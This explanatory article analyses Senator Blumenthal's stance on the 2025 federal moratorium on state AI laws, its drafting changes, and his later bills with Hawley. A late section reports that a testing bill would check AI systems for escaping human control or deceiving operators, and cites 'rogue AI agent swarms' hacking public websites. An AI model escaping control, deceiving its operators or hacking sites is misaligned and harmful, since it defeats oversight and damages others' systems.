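# Senator Richard Blumenthal's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

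## What the moratorium would have done to state AI laws

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has represented Connecticut in the United States Senate since January 2011 and sits on its Judiciary Committee. He was the state's attorney general for the previous twenty years, and his work in that role included consumer protection and personal privacy, according to his office. In 2025 he opposed a plan by congressional Republicans, usually known as the moratorium, to bar states and localities from enforcing most of their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The House of Representatives passed it as part of a tax and budget bill on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1, by 99 votes to 1.

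Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare AI companies from having to follow fifty different sets of rules, but their text would have preempted state AI laws without putting federal ones in their place. The wording changed several times between May and the end of June, which greatly affected which laws a state could still enforce and what it would have to give up to enforce them.

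### The House text

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. It also barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) includes the full clause. The ban covered only enforcement, so a legislature could still pass an AI law, as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. But it would have little reason to pass a law that it could not enforce.

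The moratorium defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "score, classification, or recommendation" to influence or replace a human decision. This definition covers a great deal of ordinary software. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, told the IAPP that the moratorium would probably preempt the law's rules on profiling consumers, although those rules never mention AI. Elkins said that profiling methods range from simple regression to neural networks, and that no judge or jury would find the boundary between them.

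The House text exempted laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to ease the adoption of AI, laws that treated AI in the same manner as other technology with comparable functions, and any provision "to the extent" that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. Because an "and" joins the first two conditions, a strict court might have required a law to meet both. Iskandar Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, read them as separate exemptions, which seems closer to what the drafters intended.

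Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the moratorium, reviewed sixteen existing state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void eight and probably spare two. The six it would likely void included Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and an Illinois law on AI in hiring. Among the eight it would possibly void was a 2023 Connecticut law that restricts the profiling of minors and lets them have their social media accounts deleted. Haykel thought New Hampshire's limits on its own agencies' use of AI were safe because they do not regulate interstate commerce. Cantwell's summary lists the same law as at risk, on the ground that agencies buy their AI commercially.

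Tennessee's ELVIS Act became the most contested example in the Senate. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) gives every person a property right in their voice, including a simulation of it. Anyone can be sued for knowingly publishing a person's voice or likeness without permission, or for knowingly distributing an unauthorized "algorithm, software, tool" or other technology whose main function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness. Both a recording artist and their label can sue. Legislators passed the act with AI voice cloning in mind, but its text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

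Violations are also a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and fines of up to $2,500 (Bailey, Pinkins and Pratt 2024, *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, traces the criminal penalty to older Tennessee law, which the ELVIS Act extended to voices. Under the House text, then, Tennessee could probably have kept prosecuting people who cloned a singer's voice. Lawsuits were less certain, because the text expressly counted "civil liability" among the burdens that states could not place on AI. Haykel rated the act as possibly void. The outcome would depend on whether a court considered only the 2024 amendments, which were evidently aimed at AI, or all of Tennessee's law on the commercial use of a person's identity, which dates from 1984 and covers much more than AI. Tennessee could not have avoided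 the House ban by refusing federal money, because the ban applied to every state.

### From a ban to a funding condition

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule, as the Transparency Coalition explains. The presiding officer then rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure, and overriding that ruling takes 60 votes.

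A bare prohibition on enforcing state law fits badly into a budget reconciliation bill. House supporters had argued that state rules might hinder the $500 million modernization of the Commerce Department, but some observers doubted this, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sought a firmer link to federal spending. He proposed adding $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund of federal grants to states for internet access. The added money would go partly to AI infrastructure, and the moratorium would become a condition of funding. Cruz made the change expecting that the House version would probably break the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State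 AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

The June 5 draft dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. It also repeated the House ban almost word for word and added a rule that states out of compliance could receive no BEAD money; the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) prints both. As the Center for American Progress notes in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), this was still in substance a freestanding ban, and so unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. Cruz's revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states to which the government obligated (legally committed) BEAD money after the bill became law. The parliamentarian cleared the provision over the weekend of June 21, which freed it from the 60-vote threshold, according to Axios'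 *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025).

A funding condition passes the Byrd rule if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be one. But the moratorium was still worded as a prohibition (no state "may enforce"). Courts have let private companies use similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act to block state laws, and Arnold and Bullock expected AI companies to do the same, either by suing first or by raising the moratorium as a defense. They argued that a right for outsiders to sue cannot be a necessary condition of a federal grant to a state. As far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on this point.

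### $500 million or $42 billion

Cruz described the arrangement as voluntary. Only a state that accepted some of the new $500 million would have to pause enforcement, according to a committee statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*.

Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, replied that the text applied to the whole $42.45 billion, using Utah as an example. The Commerce Department had already obligated $317 million of BEAD money to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. The revised text barred the obligation of any amounts under "this section" for spending by a state "or any other subgrantee" that did not comply, and "this section" is the statute that authorizes the entire program. On that reading, Utah's $317 million would be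 frozen until the state certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws, even if it sought none of the new money. The department could also take the grant back for noncompliance and reissue it with the pause as a condition.

The wording favored Cantwell. The parliamentarian evidently saw a problem too. On June 26, senators said she had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Gross (2025) reported in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* that a new draft followed on June 27 and that she allowed a narrower version to stay in the bill.

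It is unclear how far the rewrite protected existing BEAD money. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the pause, accepted that the rewrite dealt with nearly all the issues it had raised about that money, but was still worried about one phrase, "amounts otherwise appropriated." Arnold and Bullock thought the June 30 text would most likely still affect the full sum, though they allowed that a court might disagree. Cantwell's office had by then switched to arguing, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money and its conditions. Cruz continued to deny that existing funds were at risk.

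How freely states could refuse the moratorium depended on how much money was at stake. The $500 million averages $10 million per state, which a state attached to its AI laws could do without, but few could do without BEAD. *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025) reports that Barry Usher, a Republican state senator from Montana, said his state could not get internet access to everyone without it. If Cruz was right about the money, many of the states with AI laws would probably have declined it and kept their laws, as a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told Senate leaders on June 30. The patchwork would then have survived, which was awkward for supporters because Lutnick had publicly promised that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". The bill could do that only if nearly every state felt compelled to comply.

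Under the Senate Commerce text, Tennessee could have kept the ELVIS Act in full force by forgoing its share of the $500 million, on Cruz's reading, or its whole broadband grant, on Cantwell's. If Tennessee had taken the money, the act would have been more exposed than under the House text, because the Senate text dropped the exemption for prosecutions. The act's enforcement would then have depended entirely on whether it counted as a "generally applicable law".

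Cruz was confident that it did. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) quotes him as saying that the text did not affect the act "in any way". The act's silence about AI lends that view some support. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was less sure. At a June 18 event transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), he said that the state would have an argument under the exception for its traditional consumer laws, but that technology companies would argue the moratorium blocked enforcement wherever a product had an AI component.

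### The Blackburn–Cruz text

On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the effect on her state's musicians, released a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and kept the link to broadband money, but let participating states keep enforcing certain kinds of law. Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions* quotes the list, which covered unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, "rights of publicity", and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The last two items closely match the subject of the ELVIS Act, which Gross reported Tennessee could keep enforcing.

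However, a law on the list would have kept its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They read the test as applying to every item in the text's list of generally applicable laws, not just the last one, common law. Their reasons were that a comma separates the test from everything before it, and that common law, being general by nature, is the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately. They added that the test could weaken protection for some laws that earlier drafts had exempted, such as those on facial recognition and data protection. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same objection about the ELVIS Act, arguing that a law against harms done with AI will burden AI more than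 other things.

Supporters read the clause more generously. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that the list only spelled out what the exemption for generally applicable laws already covered, and predicts that states would stretch that exemption to regulate AI through nominally general laws. That prediction may be fair, but it does not supply another meaning for "disproportionate", and Arnold and Bullock's reading fits the wording better.

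A court might still have exempted one part of the ELVIS Act from the pause but not another. The act's rule against publishing someone's voice without permission applies to AI-generated recordings and also to a human impressionist's, if listeners would readily take it for the singer's. The rule against distributing cloning tools applies almost entirely to AI developers and looks much more vulnerable. Tennessee could have avoided the question by declining the new money, which would have cost it little if Cruz was right about BEAD. If it had accepted the money, a voice-cloning company accused of violating the act could have cited the pause in its defense, and a judge would have had to decide whether the exemption written with Tennessee's law in mind covered it.

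## What Blumenthal said against it, and how the argument holds up

Blumenthal seems to have said little in public about the moratorium while Congress was considering it. No well-known speech, press release or interview from May to July 2025 sets out his objections, and the clearest evidence of his position at the time is second-hand. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023, said in June that the two were preparing an amendment to strip the provision. They planned to file it if the moratorium survived Byrd rule review.

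Some of his colleagues were much more vocal. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained on the Senate floor on June 3 that Republicans were choosing "a sledgehammer over a scalpel" (Congressional Record, 2025). Blackburn spoke against the moratorium at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on deepfakes on May 21, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, praised her for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, does not list Blumenthal among the senators present.

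Blumenthal made his fullest remarks on the underlying issues about a year later, when he spoke about AI companies at a Judiciary Committee vote on April 30, 2026, and about preemption on a press call on June 26, 2026. Neither occasion was about the moratorium, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of what he thought in 2025. Combined with what other opponents said in 2025, they suggest the argument that states must stay free to act because Congress has not set rules for AI and companies will not restrain themselves. Blumenthal made the point about companies himself, and he has defended state law against preemption. The point about Congress comes from other opponents, mainly state attorneys general.

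### Connecticut's interest

Blumenthal enforced state law as Connecticut's attorney general. That experience may well have made him hostile to a ban on enforcement, though this is a guess. William Tong, the current attorney general, signed two letters against the moratorium.

The first letter, from 40 attorneys general, reached Congress on May 16, 2025. The signers included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. The attorneys general called it irresponsible to block all state action "while Congress fails to act in this area". In a passage quoted by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they argued that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with a workable federal framework.

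Only six states backed the June 23 letter to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. By then Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband money, but the signatories still objected to any proposal that would unduly constrain the states, whether by directly preempting their laws or by attaching conditions to federal funds (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025)). They also argued that AI's risks to privacy could not wait ten years for federal action, and that state privacy laws already dealt with some of the harm. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) summarizes these points.

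Connecticut had fairly few AI rules to lose in 2025. Cantwell listed Connecticut residents' right to opt out of profiling among the protections at risk. A much broader measure, Senate Bill 2, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, had just failed. The state Senate passed it in May, but the state House never voted on it because legislators expected Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it, according to WSHU's *CT leadership opposes federal AI regulation* (2025). James Maroney, the Democratic state senator who championed the bill, was one of five Connecticut legislators who signed a separate letter to Congress against the moratorium. He said the moratorium would stop states from protecting children online, fighting deepfake pornography and regulating self-driving cars.

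So the state's main interest was in laws it had not yet passed. This became clearer in 2026, when the legislature passed Senate Bill 5, an AI bill that included parts of the governor's proposals. Tong welcomed it, telling CT Mirror that neither state nor federal law had kept pace with AI. Under the House text, Connecticut probably could not have enforced much of what Senate Bill 5 says about AI until 2035.

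### The gap in federal law

The claim that Congress had failed to act was nearly true. CT Mirror noted in July 2025 that President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that May, making deepfake pornography a federal crime. But the act deals with one harm, while the moratorium would have reached state laws on hiring, profiling, insurance and much else.

Blumenthal had his own reasons to doubt that Congress would fill the rest of the gap. He and Blackburn are the lead sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it stalled in the House over First Amendment concerns, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. If a bill with 91 Senate votes could not become law, a general AI law would presumably have had a harder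 time.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped write the House language, told NOTUS that it was meant to make way for an eventual national standard (*Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*). In this reply, he accepts that there was no such standard yet. States would have had to rely on a future Congress to create one, and the moratorium did not require Congress to pass anything during the ten years.

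The moratorium would probably have made Congress less likely to act on AI, though a supporter could argue that voters would not tolerate an unregulated industry for long. AI companies that face many different state laws have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single national one, and will probably accept some federal duties in return. The moratorium would have freed them from state laws without imposing any duties, so they would have had much less reason to bargain. Congress has been slow even with the states still free to legislate. By late September 2026, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

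### Whether companies can be trusted

Blumenthal's best-known line on self-regulation, "I'm done with 'trust us,'" comes from the April 30, 2026 committee vote on a bill he wrote with Hawley to ban AI companions for minors. He argued that neither Big Tech nor AI companies could be relied on to have a conscience. He said social media had shown that it could not regulate itself, and he cited testimony from parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. He also predicted that, whatever companies said in public, they would work against the bill behind the scenes with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists". His office published the full remarks in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

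Obernolte gave the best reply to this about a year before Blumenthal spoke. He said in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) that the attorneys general's claims were unfounded because states could still enforce their traditional consumer protection laws. If so, the moratorium would not have left companies to police themselves, since a state could still have sued a company in state court for lying to its customers about a chatbot.

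General laws of this kind can be powerful. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features (Casper, 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*). Negligence is an old and general legal doctrine, and a plaintiff can use it without an AI statute.

However, the reply has two weaknesses. First, nobody knew how broadly the courts would apply the moratorium. If any AI component was enough to bring a product under it, as Tennessee's attorney general feared companies would argue, then a social media feed that selects videos with machine learning would have qualified. Second, general laws do not cover everything a legislature might reasonably want to regulate. They punish deception and carelessness, usually after someone has been hurt, but they do not settle whether a company may offer a simulated friend to a twelve-year-old, which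 is the subject of Blumenthal and Hawley's bill. Obernolte's point shows that some critics exaggerated what states would lose, but it leaves much of Blumenthal's objection unanswered.

Another problem with using Blumenthal's distrust of companies as an argument against the moratorium is that it supports regulation in general, whether by Congress or by the states. The chatbot bill is a federal bill. *CT AI experts support federal regulation of the industry* (Udoma, 2025) describes a briefing he held in Hartford in August 2025, a month after the moratorium's defeat, to promote another federal bill, on personal data and copyrighted work. Someone could agree with everything he said about Big Tech and still conclude that Congress should write the rules and override the states. His distrust counts against the moratorium only because Congress had not written those rules.

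### The case against fifty sets of rules

Most Republican senators who spoke to NOTUS in May 2025 liked the aim of the moratorium, even if they had not read it closely. Cruz called it "sound policy". Mike Rounds of South Dakota made the fullest case, arguing that AI is interstate commerce, that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would slow its development, and that America's adversaries would benefit. Katie Britt of Alabama was undecided, but told Privacy Daily that the country should do nothing that might keep it from winning the AI race against China. Thune, the majority leader, said on May 13 that he had yet to review the language, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

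Lamont, a Democrat, shared the Republicans' worry about conflicting rules. He told WSHU that it was "insane" for fifty states all to do their own thing, and that it would slow innovation in Connecticut. Conflicting rules do raise companies' costs, particularly for start-ups, which cannot spread the expense of lawyers and compliance staff over a large business. The six states replied in their June letter that states cooperate and build on one another's laws, so the differences are smaller than companies fear.

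Privacy law offers some support for both sides. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share many concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way. He was most concerned about state rules for frontier AI (the most advanced models), some of which he thought touched on national security.

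This is a good argument for national rules on frontier models, but a much weaker one for the moratorium, which also covered ordinary software and set no national rules. Lamont's complaint also supports national rules better than it supports the moratorium. He wanted "the feds" to step up with guardrails for children so that Facebook would not have to follow fifty versions of them. The moratorium would have spared Facebook the state versions without creating federal guardrails.

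Rounds's point about interstate commerce shows that Congress has the power to override state AI laws, but it does not address Blumenthal's objection, which was to how Congress proposed to use that power. Blumenthal's own bills depend on Congress's power to regulate the same companies nationwide. Some other opponents did dispute Congress's power, including a state lawmaker who told Privacy Daily that the House plan exceeded Congress's authority under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government.

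The argument about China is harder to assess, because neither Rounds nor Britt said which state laws would slow the United States down, or by how much. It is plausible for rules that could delay the training or release of a frontier model, but not very persuasive for laws against the harms that Blumenthal talked about most. Some companies would lose customers if a state banned AI companions for children, but it is difficult to see how that would help China build better models. Supporters would have had a stronger case if they had limited the moratorium to laws on frontier development.

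### How much preemption Blumenthal would accept

On the June 2026 press call, Cantwell mentioned reports that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that might combine protections for children with preemption of state AI laws. Blumenthal then said that preemption "should not be a part of it, period". He was most likely rejecting that combination rather than ruling out preemption in every form.

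KOSA is better evidence of what he would accept. He, Blackburn, Thune, Schumer and other senators introduced the current version on May 14, 2025 (U.S. Congress' *Kids Online Safety Act*), one day after a House committee approved the moratorium. KOSA contains preemption language, and Casper reports that the House used similar language in its package of children's bills, the KIDS Act.

The House language overrides state laws only where they "conflict" with the federal act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act*. Courts usually find a conflict if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A state law that forbade gaming platforms to limit users' spending would probably be preempted, while one that gave parents more control than the federal act does would survive. Every state therefore gets at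 least the federal protections and can add to them.

If KOSA's clause works in much the same way, as Casper's comparison implies, then Blumenthal has sponsored a bill that would override some state laws, so he does not oppose all preemption. But the moratorium was a very different kind of preemption. It contained no federal protections for a state law to conflict with, so a state law could have been consistent with every other federal statute and still have been unenforceable.

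Blumenthal and Cantwell objected to similar wording in the House package because the House had removed KOSA's duty of care, which in their view changed what the clause would do. A state lawsuit based on a duty of care to minors is consistent with a federal law that imposes one, but if federal law expressly says that it creates no such duty, platforms can argue that the lawsuit conflicts with what Congress decided. Blumenthal said that companies wanted the House bill because juries in New Mexico and California were holding them liable, and that it would give them "a free pass". It is uncertain whether courts would accept the platforms' argument, since conflict preemption is usually narrow. Still, the objection is consistent with his support for KOSA, because a preemption clause takes away more when the federal standard is weaker.

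Other opponents of the moratorium were willing to give up more state authority. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, thought the best system would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards. He opposed the moratorium because those standards did not exist yet (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). Blackburn made a similar argument at the May 2025 hearing, saying there could be no moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Blumenthal's 2026 remarks do not go that far. He described state lawsuits as worth keeping in their own right, and Cantwell said on the same call that she wanted both a strong federal statute and a continuing role for the states.

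The difference matters more now that Republicans are offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. Blackburn put KOSA into a draft of a broader AI law, and the IAPP expected this to test Blumenthal in particular, since he might have to explain passing up a chance to enact his own bill. Even some supporters of preemption disliked the trade. In its statement *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the removal of the moratorium a mistake but warned that tying preemption to children's safety could sabotage the debate on both.

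A harder case for Blumenthal would be a bill with strong rules for AI itself. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft in September 2026 that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The complaint that Congress was preempting state law without putting federal rules in its place would not apply to this bill. Under Weiser's position, a senator could vote for it if the federal standards were good enough. A senator who wanted a floor like KOSA's would ask that the bill override only state laws that conflict with its rules, and Blumenthal's remarks in June suggest that he would ask for this.

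## What Blumenthal and Hawley did together, and what each did alone

Blumenthal and Hawley called for a federal AI law well before the moratorium. In 2023, Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. That September they published a framework for an AI law, which Blumenthal called the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

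Under the framework, AI developers would have needed a license from an independent oversight body, which could audit them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the other four parts as legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Under the part on legal accountability, people could have sued AI companies for breaching their privacy, violating their civil rights or causing other harms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Congress would also have made clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

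The framework does not seem to have dealt with preemption. Under it, the oversight body would cooperate with other enforcers, so the senators evidently did not expect that body to police AI alone, but this does not settle whether states could have set stricter rules.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, but no comprehensive bill appears to have followed. Instead, he and Hawley put parts of the framework into three narrower bills, which they introduced after the Senate removed the moratorium.

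### Parallel opposition to the moratorium

Hawley publicly attacked the moratorium from the start. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he told NOTUS in May 2025, adding that he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights". He suggested that individuals have a right to protect their personal information, and artists their songs and writing, and he thought the moratorium would stop states from protecting those rights. On June 12 he called it "extremely broadly written" (Whitford and Hughes, 2025, *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*).

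On June 25 Hawley, Blackburn and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to Thune asking him to drop the provision, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025). Blumenthal did not sign. The letter came from three Republicans to their own party's leader while the party was divided over the provision, and a Democrat's signature would probably not have helped, so its absence is little evidence of how strongly he felt. Hawley's opposition also threatened the moratorium more than Blumenthal's did, because Republicans could lose only a few of their own votes and still pass the budget bill.

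Hawley said in June that he and Blumenthal were preparing an amendment against the moratorium. This is their only joint step against it on record, and there is no sign that they filed the amendment. By June 26, Markey intended to offer an amendment to strip the provision, and Cantwell was working on another with Blackburn as co-sponsor. The Senate eventually adopted one in Blackburn's name. Hawley and Blumenthal do not seem to have issued a joint letter or statement on the moratorium. They mostly opposed it separately, and Hawley did nearly all of the public arguing.

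### Lawsuits over personal data and creative work

On July 16, 2025, two weeks after the vote, Hawley held a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works, which he called "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". The hearing record does not list Blumenthal as present. Five days later the two senators introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), which covers personal information and creative work. Hawley had told NOTUS that states should be free to protect both.

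The bill would let people sue anyone who collects, uses or sells their "covered data" without their express consent. A winning plaintiff could recover their actual losses, three times the defendant's profits from the data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest, and could also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force people into arbitration or keep them out of class actions, so a class action by a million people could cost a company at least $1 billion.

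Consent would not count if a company obtained it by deception, or if the company required it to use a product and then took more data than the product reasonably needed. A company also could not get consent to share data with third parties by linking to a privacy policy. Individuals would enforce these rules by suing in federal or state court, and the bill gives no government agency a role in enforcement.

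The bill's approach to state law is nearly the opposite of the moratorium's. It preserves every state law in force on the day it is enacted and lets states provide stronger protections than its own. With the bill in force, a Tennessee singer could have sued an AI company under federal law for training on their recordings without permission, and under the state's ELVIS Act for imitating their voice.

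Lawyers mainly complain that the bill is vague. According to National Law Review, the definition of covered data could be clearer, and on the broadest reading would include IP addresses, browsing history and purchasing patterns. The definition also includes copyrighted work that the creator never registered, although current law requires registration before an infringement suit. The bill applies to "any person", so an ordinary shop that tracked its customers' purchases might be liable. The sponsors do not seem to have answered this directly, but Blumenthal's remarks suggest that he wanted the bill to reach well beyond AI training. He said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, that companies should be liable for collecting, monetizing or sharing personal information without express consent.

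The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Blumenthal and Hawley introduced it, and Congress Docket's page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* listed no further action as of June 2026.

### Federal testing of advanced models

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

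The department would test how likely a system was to escape human control, deceive its operators, help foreign adversaries build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. The tests would also cover significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market. A company could not release a system if it had not taken part or had withheld information, but the bill sets no level of risk that would keep a cooperative company's system off the market.

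This is a step back from the licensing the two senators proposed in 2023. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing, and Congress would then decide whether to enact it. The bill also asks for options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

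Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that requiring companies to provide information, under threat of penalty, amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and that the bill provides no new money. The first objection is partly right, because a company that cannot sell its product without cooperating is already regulated. But the bill says openly that the tests are meant to prepare for further federal oversight. Hawley described it as "common-sense testing and oversight" that would keep Congress and the public better informed (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Neither he nor Blumenthal seems to have explained how the department would pay for the work.

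The bill gives state attorneys general no role and does not mention state law. Courts would therefore probably hold that it preempts only state laws that conflict with it, and a state could most likely keep requiring its own safety reports.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had led the push for the moratorium. A year later, in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and argued that "[i]ndustry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Two weeks later, wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety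 talks stall out in Senate*).

### Chatbots and minors

The GUARD Act (*Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*) has advanced furthest of the joint bills. Hawley is the official sponsor of all three, though Blumenthal's office describes this one as "Blumenthal-Authored". By May 2026, another 18 senators had joined them on this bill, including Blackburn and Britt.

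The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with its user, and that also expresses lasting affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or sentient being. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until they had checked the user's age, and then bar minors. A typed birth date alone would not be enough. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it was an AI, and could not pose as a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

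The bill also creates two crimes, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, and the other covers those that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. A company would be guilty only if it knowingly or recklessly offered such a chatbot to the public.

The U.S. attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation of the rules on age checks and disclosure. State attorneys general could also sue, but only for a court order to stop the violation. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, incorrectly says that state officials could also enforce the fines.

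The GUARD Act preserves any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as its own rules. It does not specify what happens to weaker laws, but companies would have to obey the federal ban regardless. A state could therefore add protections but not choose a milder policy, such as letting teenagers use companions with a parent's permission.

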